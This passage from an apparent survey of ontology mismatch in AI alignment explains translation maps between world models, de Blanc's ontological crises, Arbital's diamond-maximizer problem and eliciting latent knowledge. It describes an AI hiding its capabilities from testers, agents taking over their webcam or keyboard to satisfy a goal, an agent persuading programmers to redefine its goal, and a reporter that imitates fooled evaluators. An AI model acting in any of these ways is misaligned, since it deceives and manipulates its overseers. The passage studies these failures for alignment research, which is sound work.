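*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) comes closest to dropping the common diagram, because it lets each party believe in a different one. In its example, a human tests whether an AI reports its abilities honestly, but the AI believes the test is for dangerous abilities. In the AI's diagram, the human loses 5 points by deploying a highly capable system, while in the true diagram the loss comes from deploying a dishonest one. A highly capable AI therefore hides its abilities, but the human can see them anyway and refuses to deploy it because it was dishonest.

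The framework matches situations across diagrams by what a party observes and which actions it can take, so the diagrams' hidden variables can differ without restriction. But the modeler has to write the human's utility into each diagram by hand, which requires already knowing how to express the human's goals in the AI's terms. A translation map would have to supply that knowledge.

### An act that the principal can't score

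Without a common set of outcomes, all of these definitions run into Wentworth's "type error". Suppose the principal's set of outcomes is *C*ᴾ and the agent's is a different set, *C*ᴬ. The agent's act *a* leads to members of *C*ᴬ, but *u* accepts only members of *C*ᴾ, so *u*∘*a* is undefined. A translation map φ from *C*ᴬ to *C*ᴾ solves this by letting the principal score the act with *u*∘φ∘*a*, but the score depends on which φ they use.

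For example, suppose the principal gives "forest" 1 point and "no forest" 0. The agent's model has three outcomes for the same piece of land, and the agent can take one of two acts with these invented probabilities:

| Act | Old woodland | Single-species plantation | Bare land |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| *b* | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Old woodland is a forest and bare land isn't. If a plantation counts as forest, *b* wins by 0.9 to 0.6. If it doesn't, *a* wins by 0.6 to 0. If it counts with probability *q*, then *b* scores 0.9*q*, and the two acts tie when *q* = 2/3.

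*Regret* is the gap between the score of the chosen act and that of the best one available. Choosing *b* gives a regret of 0 if plantations count and 0.6 if they don't. Choosing *a* gives 0.3 if they count and 0 if they don't. A cautious agent would choose *a* because its worst case is smaller, while one that trusted a *q* of 0.8 would choose *b*. When *q* is 2/3, either choice has an expected regret of 0.2, so asking the principal first would be worth up to 0.2 points.

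Asking the principal helps if they already have a view about plantations that the agent doesn't know. But if the principal has never considered whether rows of identical spruces make a forest, there may be no answer to discover, in which case the regret from choosing *b* has no definite value. More data about the land wouldn't help, because both parties can already agree on what will grow there and how likely it is.

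An agent that prefers *b* can pass or fail the formal definitions depending on the translation. Its preference satisfies the condition in Theorem 3.4 if plantations count and violates it otherwise. If the principal's neutral level is 0.5, then *b* is beneficial in Carey and Everitt's sense under one translation (0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4) and harmful under the other (0 − 0.5 = −0.5). Alice and Rob might estimate the score of *b* as 0 and 0.9, and exchanging weather forecasts would not bring their estimates closer. The assistance game handles this best, because θ can record whether plantations count, provided the human knows whether they do.

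The mismatch in the forest example is comparatively easy to resolve because the agent's model is more detailed than the principal's. Once the principal has decided how to classify plantations, each of the agent's outcomes falls under exactly one of the principal's, and every act has a definite score.

When the categories cut across each other, φ has to use probabilities, and these can change when the agent acts. Suppose the principal gives a hectare of natural forest 1 point and anything else 0, while the agent's model divides wooded land into evergreen and deciduous. A survey finds that 40% of the evergreen land and 80% of the deciduous land is natural, so φ gives a hectare of evergreen land an expected score of 0.4 and a hectare of deciduous land 0.8. The agent can either save a hectare of ancient fir trees from clearing or plant a hectare of bare land with poplars. It plants the poplars,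 because they are deciduous and the firs are evergreen. But the principal would give the poplars 0 and the firs 1. The survey was accurate for the forests that existed at the time, but it did not cover trees the agent planted later.

When an agent's model omits a variable that people care about, every possible φ can fail in the same way. Suppose the agency accepts storm damage but wants to stop loggers, and the agent's model records only whether land is bare. Ten hectares are at risk, five from storms and five from loggers. Rangers would stop the loggers, and a windbreak would stop the storm damage. Either way, five hectares end up bare. The two acts have identical outcomes in the agent's model, so any φ defined on those outcomes gives them identical scores. But only the rangers prevent the damage the agency cares about. A translation that also used the agent's actions could distinguish the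 two cases, but only if someone knew that rangers deter loggers and could add that fact.

### Leaving something out of the objective

An ontology mismatch is easy to confuse with an incomplete objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with *L* attributes, all of which the human values. The human gives the robot an objective that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. Resources are limited, so the robot can increase one attribute by reducing another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. They also identify when the human can end up arbitrarily badly off, provided the missing attributes can fall low enough.

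Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The human's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the feed starts with 5 of each, and no attribute can fall below 0. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and values them equally, the robot will raise both to about 7.1 and let the others drop to 0. The human's utility then falls from 20 to about 14.1.

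This loss of 5.9 points is well defined because the human's utility function assigns a value to every state the robot can reach. The model of the world still includes diversity and community well-being, even though the human left them out of the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the human revise the objective at intervals, or that the robot leave unmentioned attributes unchanged. Both remedies depend on those attributes being in the model. A robot can't hold community well-being steady if its model has no variable for it, and nobody can calculate the loss from neglecting it until someone specifies which of the robot's states contain more well-being.

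Less mathematical accounts of alignment can also miss the difference. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, adapts the economic theory of delegation to AI. In this theory, misalignment can arise because the system's objective doesn't capture the principal's true goal, because one party knows things the other doesn't, or because several principals want different things. The forest example has one principal, and both parties can know every relevant fact about the land, so the misalignment would have to come from the first cause, a faulty objective. But the agent's objective could be the word "forest", copied exactly from the principal's instructions. To find the fault, someone would first have to know how the principal's word applies to the agent's outcomes.

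### When a shared set of outcomes is harmless

There is a good argument for assuming that the principal and the agent share a set of outcomes. People and AIs live in the same world, so let Ω be the set of all possible complete descriptions of it. Whether there is a forest is some function *h* of such a description, and whatever the agent's model represents is another function, *r*. The principal's utility is then *u*∘*h* and the agent's is *v*∘*r*, so both are defined on Ω. On this view, a common set always exists, even if neither party can describe it.

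A theorist can write *h* without knowing which function it is, but an engineer who wants an AI to act on *u*∘*h* has to find that function, which is the pointers problem. Pairing the two parties' states has a similar drawback. If each combination, such as "forest" with "plantation", counts as one joint state, the overlaps in Nayebi's procedure are no longer all empty, but Rob now needs *q*, the probability that a plantation is a forest.

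The defence works much better for negative results. Nayebi presents the agreement framework as a best case and concludes that anything inefficient within it should be avoided in practice. Herrmann and colleagues argue that if delegation is hard with perfectly rational agents whose reasoning is easy to follow, it will be harder with real ones. Both arguments extend to ontologies. A problem that allows different sets of outcomes includes the problem with one set as a special case, so its worst case must be at least as hard. Positive results don't carry over in this way. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is beneficial if it obeys shutdown requests, makes sure that the human asks for shutdown when it is needed, and can always stop without causing harm, but their guarantee holds only for the *U* in their diagram.

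A shared set is also harmless if it leaves out only details that the principal doesn't care about. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building a shape out of blocks. The person doesn't mind where the shape stands or which way it faces, so the model treats arrangements that differ only in these ways as one state. At most of the intermediate stages that matter, this reduces the choice to placing a block on top or at the side. The simplification is safe because the merged states have the same utility and respond to actions in the same way. If the person did care about the location, perhaps because the blocks were in front of a door, the simplification would hide the problem from the robot.

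Sometimes the parties can disagree about the translation without harm, because the same act is best under every translation. Suppose act *b* produced a plantation with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9. It could then score at most 0.5, against 0.6 for act *a*, so *a* would be the better choice no matter what counts as a forest. Much everyday delegation is probably like this. When Alice decides whether to let Bob open a box of money, the possible results are sums that both of them understand.

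This protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable. Herrmann and colleagues call the acts and decision problems available to an agent its "reach", and they point out that an advanced AI will have options that people lack. Some of those options will lead to outcomes that the principal's categories were never meant to cover. Theorem 3.4 is an extreme case because it assumes that any two acts can be combined into another act, which follows one in some states and the other in the rest. An AI that books train tickets will seldom produce anything its user can't classify, but one that designs new species of tree might do so often.

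## Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

An AI that learns may replace the model in which its programmers defined its goal. De Blanc imagines an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It starts with classical physics, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. Then it switches to a quantum model, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so its utility function no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent can't plan until it has a way to apply the old goal to the new model.

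Programmers who wrote both models by hand can inspect every state, but they still have to decide which new states correspond to which old ones. This is hard even in a model with five states.

### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc works with *finite state models*. Each has a finite list of hidden states that the agent never sees directly. When the agent takes an action *x*, the model moves from its current hidden state to a new one, with probabilities given by a transition matrix *T*ˣ. The new state then produces a sensor reading, with probabilities given by an output matrix *A*. Subscripts distinguish the old model, *O*₀, from the new one, *O*₁. Both models have the same actions and possible readings.

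The utility function *U* scores only the states of *O*₀. De Blanc therefore looks for a translation map φ that goes backwards, from new states to old ones, and scores each new state *s* with the composed function *U*∘φ:

(*U*∘φ)(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*(*t*)

The sum runs over the old states *t*, and φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability φ assigns to *t* given the new state *s*. A new state that translates into one old state with certainty has that state's utility. Otherwise, its utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

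De Blanc wants a φ that lets each model simulate the other. This also requires a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not exactly undo φ. Suppose the agent wants to predict what action *x* will do in the new model. It can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old model's *T*₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to *T*₁ˣ, the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction. The models should also predict similar sensor readings, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁φ⁻¹ close to *A*₀.

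De Blanc measures closeness with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If *P* is the true distribution and *Q* the approximation, it is

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) × log₂(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If *P* makes an outcome certain and *Q* gives it 50%, the divergence is 1 bit. If *Q* gives no probability at all to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite. De Blanc adds up the divergences for every state, and his method looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total:

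Σₓ D(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ D(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

The two sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words. The formula printed in his paper multiplies matrices whose sizes don't match.

### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensor reports the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total divergence, a method called hill-climbing. Its best result was this φ:

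| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In de Blanc's example, the agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so the old squares have utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Composing these with φ gives the new squares utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the goal carries over exactly, as most people would expect.

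Now suppose the goal had been to stand on the third square, with utilities of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The same matrix gives the new squares utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent will walk to the fourth square. That is correct if its owner wanted it one step from the right end. But if the owner wanted it beside a charging point two steps from the left end, it should stop on the new third square, which has less than half the utility of the fourth. In the four-square corridor, both descriptions fit the same square, so the owner never had to choose between them.

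One goal carries over because it is practically an observable, while the other becomes ambiguous because it depends on a latent variable. Only one square in each corridor gives the sensor reading "right end". If φ matched the new right end with any other old square, *A*₀φ would give that reading zero probability and the divergence would be infinite. The squares between the ends all give the same reading, so they differ only in the number of steps to each end, which changed in the new model.

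The two models also match less closely than they appear to. Moving right from the middle square always takes the agent to the fourth, but when the old model simulates this step, de Blanc's published matrices give the fourth square a probability of only 36% and the right end about 50%. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the middle square is recovered only 28% of the time.

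The value 0.496 measures how closely the middle square resembles the old third one, not the chance that the agent is in the right place. The agent may know for certain that it is on the middle square, but *U*∘φ treats the resemblance as a probability. As a result, the agent would slightly prefer a coin toss between the fourth square and the left end to standing on the middle square for sure. This near-tie suits neither of the owners above, because the one who wanted the agent one step from the right end would much prefer the coin toss, and the one who wanted it beside the charging point would much prefer the middle square.

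### What the criterion leaves out

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would improve on it. The method doesn't work if the agent gains a new sensor or motor, because both models must have the same readings and actions. It also assumes time steps of equal length and becomes impractical for large models. Hill-climbing can stop at a *local optimum*, a pair of maps that no small change improves even though a better pair exists. De Blanc's program found several of these, and the published matrix is the best of ten runs. An agent that stopped at a different local optimum could have ended up with a different goal.

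Better algorithms might remove some of these limits, but the criterion would still not depend on what the agent values. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. Suppose the old model has two states, "next room occupied" and "next room empty", which give the same readings and respond to every action in the same way. Swapping them in both maps leaves every divergence unchanged, so for each solution that matches them correctly, another that reverses them scores equally well. If the agent's task is to keep quiet when someone is next door, the reversed solution will have it drill through the wall when the room is occupied. Similarly, the rangers Ana and Ben made identical choices because nothing they saw or did depended on the difference between them.

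De Blanc suggests that programmers could write a utility function for one model they understand and, before switching the agent on, have a computer translate it into every other model the agent might adopt. That would at least let them check some of the translations before the agent runs. In the corridor example, though, they would have to check the translations against a preference about the middle square that they may not have formed yet.

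### Discovering an outcome nobody had considered

Decision theorists have studied a milder version of the problem, in which a person discovers new possibilities but keeps all the old ones. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, worked out how that person's beliefs change under some natural-looking axioms. One of their examples is Columbus, who could consider reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a continent he had never imagined. In their theory, a state specifies the consequence that each available act would have. Two acts with two possible consequences make 2² = 4 states, and discovering a third consequence makes 3² = 9.

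Ordinary Bayesian updating removes possibilities. When evidence rules some of them out, the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism does the opposite. New possibilities take probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratio between any two old states *s* and *s*′ stays the same:

π(*s*) / π(*s*′) = π\*(*s*) / π\*(*s*′)

Here π is the person's probability before the discovery and π\* the probability after it.

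Suppose, with invented numbers, that Columbus thinks that if he sails, he has a 20% chance of reaching India, a 50% chance of turning back and a 30% chance of sinking. If he then assigns 10% to reaching an unknown continent and scales the others down in proportion, they become 18%, 45% and 27%. Suppose also that his utilities are 100 for reaching India, 40 for turning back, 0 for sinking and 45 for staying at home. Before he considers the continent, sailing has an expected utility of 20 + 20 = 40, so he stays at home. Afterwards it has an expected utility of 36 + 0.1*v*, where *v* is the utility of reaching the continent, so he should sail if *v* is more than 90.

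The theory preserves the utilities of the old outcomes and the ratios between the old probabilities, but it doesn't determine *v* or the 10%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge the gap in the probabilities and argue that it is no worse than in the standard theory, which doesn't determine a person's first probabilities either. That seems fair for beliefs, because later evidence can correct a poor starting point, but no evidence from a voyage would correct a poor choice of *v*.

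The old utilities stay fixed by assumption, because one of the axioms requires that the person's ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes not change as awareness grows. This is reasonable for Columbus, since how bad he considers drowning doesn't depend on whether America exists. The axiom doesn't cover de Blanc's temperature agent, because its old outcomes are missing from the new model.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson also dispute the rule for beliefs. They argue that reverse Bayesianism is compelling only under its advocates' assumptions, and that growing awareness makes it harder to tell a person's old commitments from new ones. Columbus could be a counterexample, because learning that a continent might lie in his way would give him reason to think reaching India less likely relative to turning back. *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø,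 2020) relaxes the theory so that a discovery can also rule out states the person had thought possible, which is closer to replacing a model than to adding to one.

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to discover something they can't yet describe. They add a "none of the above" entry, with its own utility, to the list of consequences. This utility is high for someone excited about the unknown and low for someone who fears it. An AI could use it to decide how cautiously to explore, but a single number for all unforeseen consequences can't distinguish welcome discoveries from terrible ones.

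In an ontological crisis, an old outcome often splits into several new ones. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends Savage's theory to cover this. Outcomes can split or merge, and the utilities of the unaffected ones stay the same apart from a change of scale. The parts of a split outcome can have any utilities. Dietrich also describes a stricter, "classical" agent, for whom the utility of a coarse outcome is the probability-weighted average of its parts' utilities.

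Even this classical condition allows many different utilities for the new outcomes. Suppose someone gave "rich" a utility of 80 and now divides it into "very rich", with a probability of 25%, and "moderately rich", with a probability of 75%. Utilities of 95 and 75 average 80, but so do 50 and 90, which would suit a person who thinks great wealth is a burden. Dietrich doubts that the condition is realistic, because people would have had to average over distinctions they had never thought of.

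### An agent that keeps its old ontology

An agent can avoid de Blanc's crisis if its programmers define its prior probabilities and its utility function on the same set of states. No evidence can then move its beliefs outside that set. The agent will either predict badly or find some arrangement of those states that reproduces what it sees, and its utility function applies in both cases. The crisis therefore arises only for an agent that can come to believe in states its utility function doesn't cover.

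This reply is correct, but it ensures only that the agent can still calculate utility. The utility function may keep producing scores long after it has stopped describing anything the programmers cared about. The best-known illustration is in Arbital's diamond-maximizer problem, which gives the AI unlimited computing power and defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This precise goal avoids the vagueness of human values, so any remaining difficulty must come from the ontology.

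A companion tutorial, *Ontology identification*, describes two things the programmers may not know. They may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, because their physics is incomplete. Or they may know exactly what carbon is but not be able to find it in the AI's model. The tutorial compares the first case to an unknown territory and the second to an unknown map.

### Why AIXI's hypotheses cannot be searched

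The natural starting point is AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter that has unlimited computing power. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out the formal framework. The agent's *history* is the sequence of its actions and observations so far:

*h* = (*a*₁, *o*₁, ..., *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

AIXI's hypotheses about the world are computer programs that take in its actions and produce its observations. A program *q* that is |*q*| bits long has a prior weight of 2^(−|*q*|), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. AIXI discards programs that predict the wrong observations. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility according to the programs that remain. Its utility comes from a reward signal that it receives with its other inputs.

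To build a diamond maximizer, the programmers would have to replace the reward with a count of diamonds in the outside world. They know what each program's output means, because it has to match the data from the AI's webcam, but they know nothing about the program's internal workings. One good predictor may simulate atoms in detail, in an unknown format, while another may not represent atoms at all. No general rule can take an arbitrary program and return the number of diamonds it represents.

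In the tutorial's extreme example, a program might predict the webcam data by simulating a huge universe, finding an advanced civilisation that evolved there, and giving that civilisation a reason to work out what AIXI will see next. To count real diamonds with this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, and read its inhabitants' thoughts. This would work only if the inhabitants had kept a tally of diamonds outside the simulation.

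If the programmers instead rewarded AIXI for pictures of diamonds, which can be part of its input, it would do best by building a device that takes over its webcam and shows it diamond pictures forever. This resembles wireheading, and the risk of such manipulation is one reason de Blanc rejects goals based on a reward signal.

Researchers have since broadened the goals that an AIXI-like agent can have. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rigorously defines a general class of utility functions for such agents and specifies the best policy for each. But it uses the same history-based framework, so it doesn't show how to find a diamond in a program.

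### A version that believes only in atoms

Another approach is to let the agent consider only hypotheses that its programmers know how to read. In an Arbital example, programmers at the start of the twentieth century know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Every simulation uses the same format, in which a carbon atom is written as the number 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s. The programmers also supply a rule for converting simulated light into webcam data, so the agent can compare its hypotheses with what it sees.

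This works until the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, which none of its universes directly contains. But a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the evidence is therefore an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates a quantum universe and sends the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic now tries to maximise the diamond *outside* this hypothetical computer. Real diamonds don't count, because on this hypothesis they are only patterns inside the computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave.

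Letting the agent believe in other kinds of physics wouldn't help by itself. Suppose it can, but its utility function finds no type-6 atoms in a quantum universe and returns the same constant, *c*, for all of them. Let ε be the small probability that the universe is made of classical atoms after all, and let *D*(*a*) be the expected amount of diamond in that case if the agent takes action *a*. The expected utility of *a* is

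ε × *D*(*a*) + (1 − ε) × *c*

The second term is the same for every action, so the agent ranks its actions by *D*(*a*) alone, even if ε is one in a trillion. Arbital therefore describes both versions of the agent as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

Programmers today know about nuclei and wouldn't make this mistake, but physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may yet find something beneath them. A more practical worry is that an AI will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers what they are made of. The programmers might show it graphite and diamonds through the webcam, note which parts of the model respond, and define the utility function in terms of those parts. The next time the AI reorganised its model to save computation, those parts might represent something else or nothing.

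### Rebinding the utility function

Most people would expect a sensible diamond maximizer that learns nuclear physics to recognize carbon atoms as atoms whose nuclei have six protons, and to count those from then on. Arbital calls producing this behaviour the *utility rebinding problem* and says that there are no candidate formulas for it. De Blanc's φ is arguably one, but it requires two explicit lists of states and a search over the maps between them. AIXI's programs come with no such list, and a universe of 10¹⁰⁰ particles would have too many states to compare.

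One of Arbital's suggestions is to use a *multi-level map*, a model that describes the same things at several levels of detail. A real agent would need one because it couldn't simulate every atom. For example, it would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would know that atoms make up the wings. Programmers could attach the utility function to a high-level concept, such as "that hard, sparkly stuff". When the agent revised its physics, it would reconnect this concept to the new lower level, and the goal would carry over with it. This is promising because the agent would need those connections for its own predictions anyway. But Arbital reports that nobody has proposed a way to do probability theory with such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

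Another idea is a *transparent prior*, which restricts the agent to hypotheses that the utility function can read but that can still represent any computable pattern. For instance, the hypotheses could all be causal models, similar to the Bayes nets described earlier. Ideally, the simplest accurate model would already include diamond in a long list of natural categories, and programmers could find it there. But AIXI-atomic suggests that if the world doesn't fit the language of causal models well, the simplest accurate model may simulate a completely different program, and the list of categories will then describe only the simulator.

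Programmers must also find the right entry on the list. They could search by description, for a thing made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons that is bonded to four similar things. They could repeat the search whenever the model changed, without knowing in advance where carbon would appear in the new model. But they would have to guess how the AI's model represents particles and bonds.

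Programmers could also define diamonds as the causes of diamond pictures. This takes less knowledge of physics, since they only have to label pictures. But a picture has many causes, including the light that enters the camera, the stone, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. Several sets of examples might narrow them down. Pictures of the same stone in different lighting would rule out the light, and pictures of diamonds made in a laboratory would rule out geological pressure.

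The resulting concept would also have to exclude glass and all other sparkly things, even when a powerful agent was searching for the easiest way to satisfy it. Arbital also describes a more unusual danger, "Christiano's hack". If an AI can reason about distant superintelligences, it may conclude that one of them is simulating it, and therefore that the most probable cause of its pictures is whatever the simulator chose. The computer that AIXI-atomic imagines would then belong to an agent with its own plans.

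### Deciding what counts as carbon

Even if we could see the AI's model perfectly, we would still have to decide what to look for in it. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier and radioactive. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts toward its goal. Its old utility function doesn't cover this case, because its old model had only one kind of carbon.

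The choice would affect what the agent does. About 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. If the agent counted only atoms with six protons and six neutrons, bonded to four others of the same kind, an ordinary diamond would get about 95% of its former score, because all five atoms would have to be carbon-12 (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). The agent would then have a reason to take ordinary diamonds apart and purify them. If it counted protons alone, it would leave them as they are. Both rules are consistent with everything the programmers said about carbon before they knew about neutrons.

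Arbital and its tutorial compare this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. For someone who has met only humans and things like rocks, the category "person" has clear boundaries. Then they learn that minds depend on brains with many parts, and that chimpanzees have some of the same parts and abilities as humans but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Knowing all the biological facts would not settle the question, because it is a question of how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brains answers it, even if they don't mean to.

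This makes rebinding partly a value judgement. De Blanc's criterion therefore couldn't be enough, even with perfect optimisation, because a map chosen for its predictions will put chimpanzees wherever they best fit the old model's dynamics. Arbital suggests separating out a more formal part of the problem, such as how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind. Solving that part would be valuable because it would get the agent from old atoms to new ones in the cases nobody disputes.

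Stuart Armstrong draws a similar distinction in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview about extending concepts to new situations. He says a car in a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but in an extreme change of ontology it may not be clear what to do. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontology identification involves several problems that need different methods. Replacing atoms with smaller particles changes a model's level of detail. Learning that pointing a finger is an insult in some cultures changes the context but not the level of detail. An agent sent to find its owner's sister, when the owner has no sister, has a goal with no basis.

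People also go through such changes, and they don't usually lose all their values. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who stops believing in God but keeps helping the poor for other reasons. In Arbital's example, some people learn that everything consists of atoms and conclude that love and free will can't exist, or that nothing matters. According to Arbital, human desires evolved to respond to the brain's ordinary picture of people and landscapes, and they don't respond to a description in terms of atoms. De Blanc thought researchers should find out how people resolve these crises, partly because an agent that serves human values might have to resolve them the same way.

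### Asking the programmers

When the agent is unsure what counts as carbon, it could ask. Arbital recommends this over averaging across the possible meanings, especially when those meanings call for different plans. In the corridor example, *U*∘φ sends the agent with the third-square goal to the fourth square, but the agent could have learned where to stand by asking one question about the charging point.

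But the agent has to identify whom to ask, and "programmer" is a term in its goals just as "carbon" is. If its goals define programmers as things made of carbon atoms and it has just concluded that only quantum fields exist, it may be unable to find any programmers to help it correct the error. Defining programmers as whoever types on a particular keyboard would avoid this, but the agent could then satisfy the definition by taking over the keyboard, just as AIXI could take over its webcam.

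An agent whose goal is to make whatever the programmers say diamond is might also try to persuade them that graphite qualifies, since graphite is easier to make. Arbital's proposed research includes showing that an agent would treat the boundaries of its categories as historical facts, which its future actions can't change. Programmers could also prevent the problem for a while by building an agent with a fixed representation, or by inspecting each change to its model before it takes effect. Inspection works only while they can read the changes as fast as the agent makes them.

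A commenter on Arbital's entry thought the whole problem was an artefact of the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, which the commenter considered a dead end for real values and probably for diamonds too. In the commenter's view, a more realistic agent would learn what "programmer" means from experience. The process that taught it the word could teach it again under the new physics, but more likely its beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its other beliefs, as people's do. The commenter still saw a real problem in getting agents to care about things in the outside world, but found this a strange way to describe it.

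The objection is strong against goals that programmers write by hand, which Arbital itself concludes they should avoid. It also removes much of the worry that an AI will lose track of the programmers, since few people lost track of their friends when they learned about quantum fields. It helps less with carbon-14 and chimpanzees, where a learner can know every fact about how a word has been used and still have to choose whether it applies. The objection also assumes the agent has learned to track the programmers themselves and not just the messages that usually come from them. Whether training can teach an AI that difference is an open question, and the same question applies to an AI trained to translate its own model into human terms.

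## Training an AI to translate its model into human terms

Instead of writing a translation map by hand, programmers could try to train an AI to produce one by rewarding it for answering questions about its own predictions the way people would. Christiano and colleagues studied this approach in a 2021 report, under the name *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). Their results were mostly negative. Human answers alone don't determine which translation the AI learns, and for each extra condition the researchers tried, they could describe a case where training might still produce the wrong translation.

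### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an AI guarding a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate. A network called the *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it expects to follow. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. But a sequence that lets a robber take the diamond and leave a glass copy on the pedestal rates as highly as one that stops the robber at the door, because the diamond still appears to be there in the footage.

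Adding cameras would help for a while, but the owner would have to keep adding sensors faster than the search found ways around them. Christiano and colleagues instead try to use information the predictor already has. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* a robber will cover the lens, it must represent the covered lens somewhere. They therefore add a *reporter*, a second output of the same network, which uses the predictor's internal results to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

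The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, so any theft or tampering is easy to spot, and people label what happened. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI takes over and people can no longer follow events.

To test this hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net. As before, the human's net has a single "location" node for the diamond, and the predictor's net has a node for every point in space. Write *z* for everything the predictor has inferred. The *direct translator* computes

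location = φ(*z*)

Here φ is the map from points to places described earlier. The *human simulator* takes only the predicted footage *v* and the actions *a* from *z*. It then answers with the location that has the highest value of

Pᴴ(location | *v*, *a*)

where Pᴴ is the probability according to the human's net. The two reporters give these answers in three cases:

| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
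|---|---|---|---|
| The robber is stopped at the door | A diamond | In the vault | In the vault |
| The robber grabs the diamond and runs | An empty pedestal | In a robber's pack | In a robber's pack |
| The robber leaves a glass copy | What looks like a diamond | In a robber's pack | In the vault |

The training data can include the first two cases, and both reporters get them right. Including the glass copy wouldn't help, because the people labelling the footage would write "in the vault", and training would then favour the human simulator, which reproduces their mistake. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters score the same on every training case. The reporters differ only when people are fooled, which is when the owner needs a reporter.

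Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of this result using causal influence diagrams. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the AI's own model. If the evaluators are never wrong during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, a training method that doesn't favor any one of the agents that perform equally well in training may produce one that imitates the evaluators. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluators.

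The theorem shows that perfect feedback can fail, but not how often it will. It also assumes that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so the problem exists even without an ontology mismatch. With a mismatch, it may be unclear what honesty requires. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model.

### Better labels

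Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. One coherent failure is enough to reject a method, even if it seems unlikely, because they want one that will keep working however capable AI becomes.

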